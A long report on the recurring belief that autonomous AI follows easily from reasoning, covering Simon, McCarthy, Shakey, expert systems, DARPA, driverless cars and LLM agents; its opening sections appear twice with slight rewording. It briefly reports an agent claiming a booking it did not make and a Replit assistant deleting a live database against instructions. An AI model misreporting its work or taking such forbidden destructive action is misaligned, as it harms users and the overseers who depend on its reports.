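# The recurring belief that autonomous AI follows easily once AI can reason

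## The belief and the terms needed to test it

One of the oldest expectations in artificial intelligence (AI) is that once machines can reason well, autonomous machines, which act reliably on their own, will follow soon and require little further invention. Since the 1950s people have held this belief about planning programs, expert systems, robots and driverless cars. Many now hold it about large language models, the systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

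In this report, reasoning means working out an answer or a plan from given information. People usually judge it by whether the answer is right. Autonomy means being able to complete a task in a changing environment without human help.

### Two claims in one belief

A forecaster can be right that autonomous AI will arrive soon but wrong that it needs little further invention, or vice versa. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, makes the claim about invention largely without the claim about timing. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he named the fundamentals as transformers (the neural-network design under today's language models), large-scale training on text, and reasoning. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would not see "anything new and fundamental" beyond them. In the same answer, he called the remaining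 work "extremely hard".

McGrew's own recollections show how the invention claim can hold without the speed claim. When OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, the staff already knew that they wanted it to use tools while it reasoned. McGrew says the idea was obvious, but it still took about six months to reach o3, the model that could do it. A model that could operate a computer was on OpenAI's internal roadmap in 2020 and took years to arrive, because the models first had to get better at handling images. By McGrew's account, neither step needed a new fundamental idea, yet the waits were very different. The speed claim could also hold while the invention claim failed, if a quick run of inventions brought autonomy soon after reasoning.

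How far off autonomy looks also depends on what one calls an agent. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that working agents would take about a decade. He had in mind something like an employee or an intern, and complained that current systems could not retain what people told them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed that such human replacements were not coming in 2025, but pointed out that good coding agents already existed if "agent" meant a model running tools in a loop. I think they disagreed mostly about what "agent" means.

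## The belief and the terms needed to test it

One of the oldest expectations in artificial intelligence (AI) is that once a machine can reason well, a machine that acts reliably on its own will soon follow with little further invention. Since the 1950s, people have held this belief about planning programs, expert systems, robots and driverless cars. Many now hold it about large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

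In this report, reasoning means working out an answer or a plan from given information, and people usually judge it by whether the answer is right. Autonomy means the ability to complete a task in a changing environment without human help.

### Two claims in one belief

A forecaster can be right about "soon" and wrong about "little further invention", or the reverse. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, holds a fairly pure version of the invention claim. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he named the fundamentals as transformers (the neural-network design under today's language models), large-scale training on text, and reasoning. He predicted that people looking back from 2035 would not see "anything new and fundamental" beyond these, though in the same answer he called the remaining work "extremely hard".

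McGrew's own recollections show that the invention claim can hold when the speed claim fails. When OpenAI trained its reasoning model o1, the staff already knew that they wanted it to use tools while it reasoned. McGrew calls the idea "pretty obvious", but it still took about six months to reach o3, the model that could do it. A model that could operate a computer was on OpenAI's internal roadmap in 2020 but took years to arrive, because the models' handling of images had to mature first. By McGrew's account, neither step needed a new fundamental idea. The speed claim could also hold while the invention claim failed, if a quick run of inventions brought autonomy soon after reasoning.

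How far off autonomy looks also depends on what "agent" means. In October 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that working agents, by which he meant something like an employee or an intern, would take about a decade. He complained that current systems could not retain what people told them. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) agreed that such human replacements were not coming in 2025, but pointed out that good coding agents already existed if "agent" meant a model running tools in a loop. Much of that disagreement was about the word. The looser meaning is more useful for testing the belief because it leaves open how autonomous an agent is. In this sense, an agent is a model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, using tools and reading the results until it stops.

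### One repair, step by step

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a small repair job that illustrates the loop. An agent has to fix a security hole in a program that lets people log in when the password field is empty.

The model itself only produces text. A scaffold, also called a "harness", is ordinary software that gives the model tools and memory and calls it in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in OpenAI's coding agent. It puts the user's request, a list of tools and a description of the working folder into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. The scaffold runs any requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls.

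To fix the login bug, the agent first has to choose which files to read, because the bug report describes a symptom but not the code responsible. An exam question would have supplied the right file. The agent then works out that the password check skips its comparison when the field is empty, and plans to make the program reject empty passwords before the check. Working out this plan is reasoning in the strict sense, and reasoning well would be enough if the job ended there.

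Next the agent edits the file, a step that can go wrong for mundane reasons. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the model made mistakes with relative file paths (addresses that depend on the current folder) after the agent had moved out of the root directory. The engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. The failure lay outside the plan, as people who think acting is a separate problem would expect, but a small change to a tool fixed it, as the invention claim predicts.

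After the edit, the agent has to check its work, because a model may report that a task is done when it isn't. Anthropic gives the example of a travel agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the repair job, the agent runs tests that try to log in with an empty password. If those pass but an older test now fails because guest accounts never had a password, the agent must work out that its own edit caused the failure, narrow the edit, and run all the tests again. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists what derailed early agents at this stage: badly formatted actions, missing observations, failed tool calls, and intermediate errors from which the agent never recovered.

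The prompt keeps growing, but a model can take in only so much text at once. Bolin explains that once the prompt passes a threshold, the scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits the detail about guest accounts, the agent may have to discover it again.

### When the diagnosis is right and the action is wrong

In one failure inside this loop, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap, a model states the right answer and then does something else. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a test designed to isolate this gap. A model manages stock for a simulated electronics importer over 26 weeks. Six hidden conditions, including port congestion and a supplier's health, change during that time, and the model sees only noisy weekly figures. Every week it places an order and writes down what it believes is happening. The paper scores the model's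 costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that restocks to a fixed level regardless of warning signs, and 1 matches a statistical policy that receives the same weekly figures as the model.

The four models tested named 84 to 88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Their scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Two scored worse than the rule that ignores all warnings, even though they named the problems slightly faster than the other two. Some orders were too small and too late, while others cost more than the stock they protected was worth.

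The result is striking but harder to interpret than it looks. The statistical policy had the simulation's true probabilities, while the models had only a description of them in words. Deciding how much to spend in response to a port delay also takes reasoning, and harder reasoning than noticing the delay. Part of the gap may therefore be between easy and hard reasoning.

Thinking longer does seem to help in simpler cases. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) gave models tasks that all required an outside tool and recorded whether each model judged the tool necessary and whether it called it. For the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B, cases where the model judged the tool necessary but didn't call it exceeded cases where it called the tool without judging it necessary by 42.58 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points. This result supports the belief, but only for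 a single decision about whether to use a tool. Another form of the gap can be closed by the scaffold instead. A model may write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when it carries out the steps itself, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that running the algorithm in an ordinary program interpreter avoids this problem.

### Reliability, error recovery and persistence

Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at the same kind of task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three. One success is enough for a demonstration, but a customer who uses the agent every day needs it to succeed repeatedly. A script that exports the payroll every night can have near-perfect reliability even though it stops if someone renames a folder and carries nothing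 over from one night to the next.

Error recovery is noticing that something has gone wrong and restoring a state from which the task can still succeed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models and injected faults such as failed tool calls. Most performed almost as well with the faults as without them. Yet they often failed to repeat their successes, and many did worse when the experimenters reworded an instruction. In a scaffold that wipes its memory after each session, such a model would have error recovery without reliability or persistence.

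Persistence is keeping to a goal, and remembering what one has learned, over a long task. The weaker models in *STOCKTAKE* come close to having only this ability. They kept working for 26 weeks and kept track of the problems, but they did not turn correct diagnoses into sensible repairs, and the simple rule would have cost less on roughly half of their runs. The scaffold partly explains their persistence, since the simulation would not advance until the model placed an order.

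### Ability and permission

In everyday use, "autonomy" also means permission to act unsupervised. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, compare this with a workplace, where an employee may be able to do a task but still need a signature first. They propose basing an agent's permission partly on whether people can undo its actions. A change to a code repository is easy to reverse, but a command to a chemical plant may not be. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) goes further and treats autonomy as a design decision, which developers can change without changing the model's capability.

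The belief concerns ability, so figures on how people use agents test it only indirectly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The median stretch was around 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumps when new models came out. New users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the product, but the smooth rise does suggest that users' trust and habits were changing as well as the models' ability. People can also give an agent more autonomy than it can handle. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant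 from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

Much of the argument depends on how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever scored well. With a mathematics problem, the model writes out its reasoning, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and a match makes that style of reasoning more likely next time. Repeating this over thousands of problems produced the reasoning models. The method needs a score, preferably one that is fast and inexpensive to produce. A verifiable task supplies it because software can check the result quickly, as the tests do for the login repair. A judgment-heavy task, such as choosing a research direction, has no quick check, and success depends on choosing well among unclear options. Epoch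 AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that tasks with harder-to-verify answers may not have shared the speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to do one such task, designing new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The training that taught models to reason can also teach them to act if most real work resembles the login repair, but that route is slower if much of it resembles designing an evaluation.

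### What would count as a lag

A lag is the measurable delay between when systems can solve a kind of problem on request and when they can do the same work unattended. If models first solve a kind of problem 90% of the time in January, and agents first finish the corresponding job alone 90% of the time in October, the lag is nine months. Both dates must be based on the same success rate, or the choice of thresholds could determine the result. A 90% chance of ten successful runs in a row requires an agent that succeeds about 99% of the time, which may come much later than October. A gap is a difference between knowing and acting in one model at one time, like the 42.58 points above. It becomes evidence about a lag only when someone measures how long later models take to close it.

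Three positions divide over that delay:

- Believers expect it to be short and expect more of the present kind of training to close it, an order of events that OpenAI also assumed when it placed agents directly after reasoners on its five-level scale of AI progress.
- Their opponents hold that acting is a separate and harder problem, which better reasoning will not solve until someone supplies missing abilities such as learning on the job.
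- In between are those who think that reasoning and reliable action improve together, with action trailing by a distance one can measure, for instance by the length of task that agents complete at a stated success rate.

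## Predictions made for planning programs, expert systems, robots and driverless cars

People who doubt that autonomy will follow easily from reasoning often point out that most of the autonomous machines researchers promised came late, if at all. But a failed forecast counts against the belief only if the forecaster expected autonomy to come from reasoning, and several of the best-known forecasters expected it to come from something else.

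### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

The economist Herbert Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell had already helped to write a program that could find proofs of mathematical theorems when they made their forecasts about AI. Simon delivered the forecasts in a speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They announced that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Their four predictions, reprinted in the Conversable Economist blog post *1957* (2020), were that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements. They also expected machines to handle the same range of problems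 as the human mind in a "visible future".

The theorem prover Logic Theorist used rules of thumb to decide which proofs to try, as did its successor, the General Problem Solver. The piece *Allen Newell* in *This Could Be Important* describes the main ones: look for the step that best closes the distance to the goal, work backwards from the goal, and split the job into smaller goals. Simon and Newell thought this kind of search would work on problems that nobody can state in numbers or solve by a fixed procedure, which they said include most of what executives decide. They also warned their audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few".

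The mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining those words. In a book chapter on Simon, Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the reply that Simon and Newell meant exactly what people mean when they use those words of humans.

A computer first beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The early researchers had expected great chess playing to reveal the core of human intellect, according to a history cited by Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts, but the win did not do this. Their methods worked on small, simplified problems, and searching gets harder very quickly as problems grow. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and ten billion possible ten-step plans, so a rule of thumb that prunes the first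 search well enough may be useless for the second.

However, none of the four predictions requires a machine to act unattended, since a person can judge a chess move, a proof or a piece of music from the page. Simon came closer to the belief in 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". (Many people date the sentence to 1965, when it appeared in his book *The Shape of Automation*.) Muehlhauser also quotes the surrounding lines, in which Simon expects people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in settings that are physically rough or involve other people, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Without those lines, the sentence sounds like a forecast of full autonomy by 1980.

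Comparative advantage here means that employers will give machines the jobs where their lead over people is largest, even if machines are better at everything. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) repeats Simon's example. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms would employ relatively more stenographers.

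Langlois also quotes another of Simon's essays from 1960, in which Simon predicted that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than twenty-five years. He based this on programs that could process complex information and on the rapid automation of factory and clerical work. He expected computers to match the brain's problem solving within about a decade, but added, "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs."

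So Simon did not think that a machine able to reason would soon be able to do physical work. He had already noticed much of what people now call Moravec's paradox. His clearest error was thinking that machine reasoning was nearly finished. Because it came decades later than he predicted, we can't use his forecasts to estimate how long autonomy takes to follow reasoning. Burck (1964), in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, also saw that computers lacked autonomy, observing that even the lowest species can live without human instruction, which no computer could do.

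### McCarthy's walk to the car

John McCarthy's paper *Programs with Common Sense* contains a purer version of the inference. McCarthy presented it at a symposium in England in November 1958 and published it the following year. It proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would hold facts as sentences in logic and deduce what to do from them. In his example, someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program deduces from premises about the desk, the car, the house and the county that the person should walk to the car. The program would obey any conclusion that took the form of a command, so acting took at most one step after reasoning.

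The Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, said in *Discussion of the Paper* that the paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He pointed out that the traveller might do better to call a taxi or cancel the flight, and that the right choice depends on the time, the distance and the speed of the car, none of which the example mentioned. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory has to pick out the few that bear on the problem, and he doubted that any program could do this for every problem. He thought a sound version of the argument would have to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

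McCarthy answered that he had meant the example as a way to study reasoning, not as a travel planner. He accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but held that the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that once researchers had solved them they could "increase the complexity of the model easily". This is a small-scale version of the belief that autonomous AI follows easily once AI can reason, though McCarthy gave no date.

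McCarthy was partly right, because one of the deepest difficulties, the frame problem, appears even in tiny examples. A logical description of an action must specify what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, or the program cannot deduce that the airport is still there after the walk to the car. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the problem in 1969. He was wrong about "easily", because practical ways around the frame problem did not make large models of the world easy to build or search. McCarthy never completed the Advice Taker, but the programming language that he and Minsky described in an MIT progress report as a tool for building it, soon known as Lisp, became the main language of AI research for decades.

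McCarthy gave up the claims that AI would come soon and that it needed no new inventions. Muehlhauser cites a recollection that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. By 1977 McCarthy was saying that it would take "five to 500 years" and need conceptual breakthroughs, which he put at 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, with the Einsteins first. A year later he gave the same range for domestic robots.

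### Shakey and its prepared rooms

The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Shakey, a computer-controlled robot on wheels, between 1966 and 1972. In its proposal of December 1965, reproduced on the robot-history page *1967*, SRI promised that the work would ultimately lead to "machines to perform reconnaissance missions that are presently considered to require human intelligence". The first project report, reprinted in Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), stated the aim as an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments". Both passages describe full autonomy as the goal, and neither gives a deadline.

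The robot's planner, STRIPS, worked on a list of statements about the world, such as which room a box was in. For every action, the programmers had written down what must be true beforehand, what the action makes false and what it makes true. To move toy block A from block C onto block B, for example, A must be on C, and nothing may be on top of A or B. The move deletes the statements "A is on C" and "B is clear", and adds "A is on B" and "C is clear". STRIPS treated everything else as unchanged, which was a practical answer to the frame problem.

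Given a goal, STRIPS first tried to prove that the goal was already true. If the proof failed, it looked for an action that would add what was missing and made that action's preconditions its new goals. Suppose the goal is to have a box in the next room. The robot can push the box through the doorway, but only if the box is at the doorway and the robot is beside it. If the robot is two rooms away, STRIPS has to find the moves that bring the robot to the box. It works backward in this way until the remaining preconditions are already true in the present situation. The method combined the General Problem Solver's search with a theorem prover.

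SRI's researchers did not assume that a robot with a good plan would succeed. Peter Hart, who helped build the robot Shakey, later described a "chasm" between a program that only has to print a plan and a robot that has to carry one out (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017).

They tried to bridge it in two ways. The first was a set of persistent routines for actions such as going through a door. Each routine was a table of conditions and responses. The software carried out the response to the first condition that held, then started again from the top. If the robot was in front of an open door, it went through. If it was near a door that might be open or closed, it took a picture. If the door was closed, the routine reported failure.

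The second was a program called PLANEX, which monitored the whole plan. For each step, it had a list of the facts that this step and all the later ones relied on. After every action, PLANEX looked for the latest step whose facts were all true and ran it next. This was usually an earlier step if a push had failed, so the robot tried again, but the robot skipped ahead if the facts for a later step happened to be true already. If no step qualified, STRIPS made a new plan.

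PLANEX could recover from some errors half a century before language-model agents. But it checked its lists against the robot's stored model of the rooms, so it could respond only to mistakes that the sensors had detected and the software had recorded.

SRI heavily adapted the robot's surroundings to suit its sensors, and Nilsson's report describes the result as "real, but contrived". SRI made boxes and wedges with flat sides and painted each surface a single colour. Black paint gave the camera good contrast but reflected too little light for the range-finder, so the team replaced it with red. They chose floor tiles with no visible markings and put a dark strip along the bottom of the walls so that the camera could find the edge of the floor. Light walls and evenly spaced fluorescent lamps removed most shadows. In the later experiments the robot's model started with 170 statements, a large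 number for the time. It listed the contents of every room except one, the "mystery room", and the software allowed for new objects only there.

Simon had written in 1960 that one can either build a machine that adapts to a changing environment or simplify the environment to suit the machine. SRI set out to build a machine that adapts but had to simplify its environment a lot. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later attacked this simplification as a flaw in the whole approach.

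Even in these rooms Shakey was slow. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, wrote that "on a very good day" it could make and carry out a plan in a matter of hours. Edward Feigenbaum, another contributor to the 2017 retrospective, guesses that it never covered a kilometre in total. The project ended in 1972 because funding conditions had changed. Hart concedes that the robot fell short of its original aims, some of which were still research problems decades later.

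To a fair extent, SRI did assume that autonomy would follow from reasoning. In its 1966 report, the team called vision one of the most important problems in designing automata but ruled out extensive research on it. They thought existing pattern-recognition methods would be good enough for testing the control programs, which were the part they cared about. When they came to build the robot, they found very little vision software they could use and had to write their own. Vision turned out to hold the robot back, and the team later described the main result of their work on it as an appreciation of how hard vision is in the real world.

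The most extreme prediction associated with Shakey is much weaker evidence. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser also quotes one of Shakey's builders, who recalled that the reporter described the robot hurrying from office to office even though SRI had never shown him a demonstration. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

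### Expert systems and the cases their authors left out

In the 1970s many researchers gave up on general problem solvers and tried to encode what specialists know about one narrow subject. An expert system stores that knowledge as if-then rules, often hundreds or thousands of them, and keeps a list of facts about the current case. The program finds a rule whose "if" part matches the facts, adds the "then" part to the list and searches again, because the new fact may trigger other rules. It stops when it has an answer or when no more rules apply.

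R1, the first expert system to be a great commercial success, checked and completed orders for computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation. A simplified rule might add a controller to any order that includes a disk drive but no controller to run it. If the controller doesn't fit in the cabinet, another rule adds another cabinet, which then needs power and cables. By 1986 R1 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was developing 500 more.

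Expert systems were brittle because their rules covered only what the people who wrote them had thought of. A program that could match a specialist within its subject might give no answer just outside it, or a wrong answer that looked like all the others, because nothing in the rules marked where the subject ended. McCarthy's 1984 essay *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* gives the example of MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. For a patient with cholera bacteria, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline. This would kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of diarrhoea long before the course was over, and MYCIN had no rules about the diarrhoea. A doctor who read the advice would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, but a machine that acted on MYCIN's advice alone would not.

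Human readers therefore hid much of the brittleness, which was fine for most customers. Technicians still put the computers together from R1's instructions. Muehlhauser concludes, on mixed evidence, that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful programs for narrow jobs rather than general intelligence. Even that excitement worried some leading researchers. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank complained that the new systems relied on techniques about twenty years old, which cheaper computing had made practical. In the same year Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning of an "AI Winter" if expectations rose too high. The expert-system market collapsed a few years later, but that was a commercial failure and hardly counts as a failed prediction of autonomy.

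### Strategic Computing

In its *Strategic Computing* plan of October 1983, the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, predicted that a new generation of computers with human-like abilities to plan and reason would let machines carry out complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy". The plan proposed three showcases: an autonomous land vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

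The step from reasoning to autonomy is more explicit in this plan than in any earlier document discussed here, and the planners' estimates for the vehicle show how they made it. They estimated that it would need an expert system of about 6,500 rules, applied at some 7,000 a second. Existing systems averaged around 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The planners thus treated an important part of driving across country as a matter of building an expert system about three times as large as usual and at least seventy times as fast. They took vision seriously and asked for far more powerful computers to handle it, but they scheduled progress in vision much as they scheduled progress in chips, as if faster hardware would bring it at a predictable rate.

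The contractor Martin Marietta built the vehicle near Denver. In May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at walking pace. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometres an hour on a road. Researchers from Hughes had also used maps and a laser scanner to send it across more than 600 metres of rough country at about 3 kilometres an hour.

*Strategic Computing* (2002), the main history of the programme, by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes a vision system that was very sensitive to the position of the sun, shadows and the quality of light. It could find the edge of the road on one test and lose it on the next. The problem was reliability, and more rules about navigation would have done little to help a vehicle that could not tell where the road was. DARPA wound the project down at the end of the 1980s.

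The pilot's assistant was a less ambitious goal. It combined several expert systems that assessed threats, monitored the aircraft's condition and suggested plans, while the pilot made the decisions. Contractors demonstrated it in flight simulators, but the Air Force never put it into service. The whole programme cost about $1 billion over ten years. Roland and Shiman credit it with significant technical successes but conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence or worked out how to coordinate its separate lines of research.

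That last difficulty came up again in software in 2016, when Karpathy was working at OpenAI on Universe, a project that tried to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. In his interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls the work "way too early". An agent pressing keys at random almost never succeeded, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Later developers did better because they started from language models that could already interpret a page.

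This history gives some support to the belief that autonomy follows easily once AI can reason. If agents failed in 2016 because they lacked an underlying ability, they may succeed once AI has it. But people can also be wrong about whether AI already has the ability it needs, as SRI was in 1966 when it believed its pattern-recognition methods were good enough to build on.

### Driverless cars

Strategic Computing also paid for research at Carnegie Mellon University, where work on self-driving vehicles continued after DARPA's own vehicle project had ended. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon minivan called Navlab 5 travelled 2,849 miles from Pittsburgh to San Diego and steered itself for about 98% of the way. Two researchers worked the pedals throughout the trip and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so. Ten years later Stanley, a Stanford car that Feigenbaum calls a great-grandchild of Shakey, won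 a DARPA race across the Mojave Desert with nobody on board. By November 2014 Google's cars had driven more than 700,000 miles, with people ready to take over.

The public promises came on the back of demonstrations like these.

| Who and when | What they promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people would ride in self-driving cars within a number of years that one could "count on one hand" | Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a service with no one at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
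| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's driving system, shut down in October 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date and has never staged the drive |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

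Brin's promise has held up best. It came true about three years late in Phoenix, and later in several other cities. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, and 15 million rides during 2025. The Chinese company Baidu had reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week the previous autumn. But most Americans still lived outside Waymo's service areas more than eight years after the latest date his promise allowed.

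The Navlab trip helps explain the delay. A car that steers itself for 98% of a journey is impressive in a demonstration, but without a driver it must also handle the other 2%, which includes roadworks, unusual junctions and people who step out from behind vans. Karpathy, who later ran Tesla's Autopilot team, calls the slow climb from 90% to 99% to 99.9% a "march of nines". The remaining failures can have serious consequences. In October 2023 one of General Motors' Cruise taxis in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

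The companies that did get driverless services working also used the second of Simon's two methods. Waymo's cars work within chosen areas that the company has mapped in detail. These areas are far less contrived than Shakey's painted boxes, since the cars deal with real traffic and pedestrians. But because the cars depend on this preparation, success in Phoenix did not give Waymo a car that could drive anywhere.

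Driverless cars are an awkward test of the belief, though, because Brin, Ford and Musk based their predictions on miles already driven under supervision and on rapid progress in recognising objects in images, not on computers having learned to reason. The record is better evidence of the time between a good demonstration and dependable service, which here was about 25 years counting from Navlab 5 and 15 counting from Stanley. Neither figure measures a lag between reasoning and autonomy, and the cars of 2020 used very different methods from the minivan of 1995.

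The cars also get some human help. When a Waymo car's software cannot choose an action with confidence, it can send a question to a person in a remote centre, who advises it but does not steer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of such junctions that day. But some cars sent requests for the remote staff to confirm before they went ahead. The requests arrived faster than people could answer them, cars stood waiting in the junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* described a similar reliance on people in 1960, when it called the large control systems of the day "semi-automatic". Their designers had set out to automate everything, and the human operators mostly did the jobs that had proved infeasible to automate.

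## The case that agents follow soon after reasoning

Simon, McCarthy and DARPA's planners all made their forecasts before anyone had a machine that could reason well about most questions. Believers say that language models have now supplied it, so the old missed dates are poor evidence against the new predictions. Their argument has four premises:

1. Reasoning is the scarce ingredient, and the rest of an agent is ordinary software.
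2. Acting means deciding again and again what to do next, with tools to carry out each decision.
3. A system that reasons well can check its own work.
4. Developers can run the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models directly on tasks that involve tools.

The case depends most on the premise about training. If such training works on a wide enough range of tasks, the belief can be true even if the other premises are partly wrong, because developers could train whatever skill was missing.

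### Why the step might be small

The idea that reasoning is the scarce part rests on how simple the other parts are. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, based on an afternoon with the code of several popular agents, calls their core loops "pretty straightforward". AutoGPT, a free program that became famous in 2023, ran much the same loop as the agent in the login repair. Any competent programmer could copy that loop. But one sample request was to plan a birthday party for a girl who likes unicorns, and very few companies could train a model able to do that. A reader commented on the 2023 blog post *On AutoGPT* that creating an agent was apparently "already a solved problem", and that only a robust way of producing workable plans was missing.

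A language model receives text from the scaffold and replies with text. Computer commands are also text, so the model's answer about what to do next can itself be the action, which makes acting look like repeated reasoning. For the robot Shakey, SRI's programmers had to write software that turned camera pictures into logical statements the planner could use, and then turned its plans into wheel movements. A coding agent needs neither conversion, because files, error messages and test results are already text. The argument is therefore much stronger for work on a computer than for physical work such as cooking.

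In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Even a system that only answers questions does better if it can choose what to look up and when to stop looking. If Gwern is right, developers who want better reasoners will end up building agents anyway.

Long tasks give an agent many chances to go wrong, but checking can catch some of its mistakes. Recognising a wrong answer is often easier than producing a right one, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. AutoGPT's designers relied on this. Before each action, the scaffold called the model a second time to judge whether the proposed action was good or bad, and why.

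Checking its own work could turn an agent that almost always fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds. An agent that makes a serious mistake on 5% of its steps has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 steps without one. If it catches and repairs four out of every five mistakes, only 1% of its steps still go wrong, and its chance rises to about 60%. This assumes that the model can see its mistakes when it looks for them. A model that has misunderstood the request may well approve work based on the same misunderstanding.

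The fourth premise is that developers can extend a training method that already works. *Teaching AI to reason* describes the original version, which uses problems such as maths puzzles. To train an agent, developers can replace the puzzle with a broken program and the written reasoning with a run of commands. The model might open files, make edits and run tests a hundred times before it stops. If the program then works, training makes the choices in that run more likely.

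Developers can train a model on whether its runs succeed, without labeling the good commands. If runs in which the model reads error messages succeed more often than runs in which it ignores them, it learns to read them. In principle, developers can get error recovery this way without inventing a method for it. But a single pass or fail after a hundred commands gives very little information about which commands mattered, so this training needs a great many runs.

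### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI built the same order of events into a scale that its leaders showed to staff in July 2024. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* gives the levels:

- Level 1, chatbots, can hold a conversation.
- Level 2, "Reasoners", can do basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
- Level 3, "Agents", can spend several days taking actions for a user.
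- Level 4 systems can come up with innovations.
- Level 5, "Organizations", can do the work of a whole organisation.

The company put itself at level 1 but "on the cusp" of level 2. It also called the scale a work in progress.

One step on this scale goes from a system with no tools to one that works with them for days. That is a large step if "several days" is part of the definition. But according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, the OpenAI document defined agents only as "systems that can take actions", and AutoGPT already met that description in 2023. So one could say that agents arrived before reasoners or well after them, depending on the definition.

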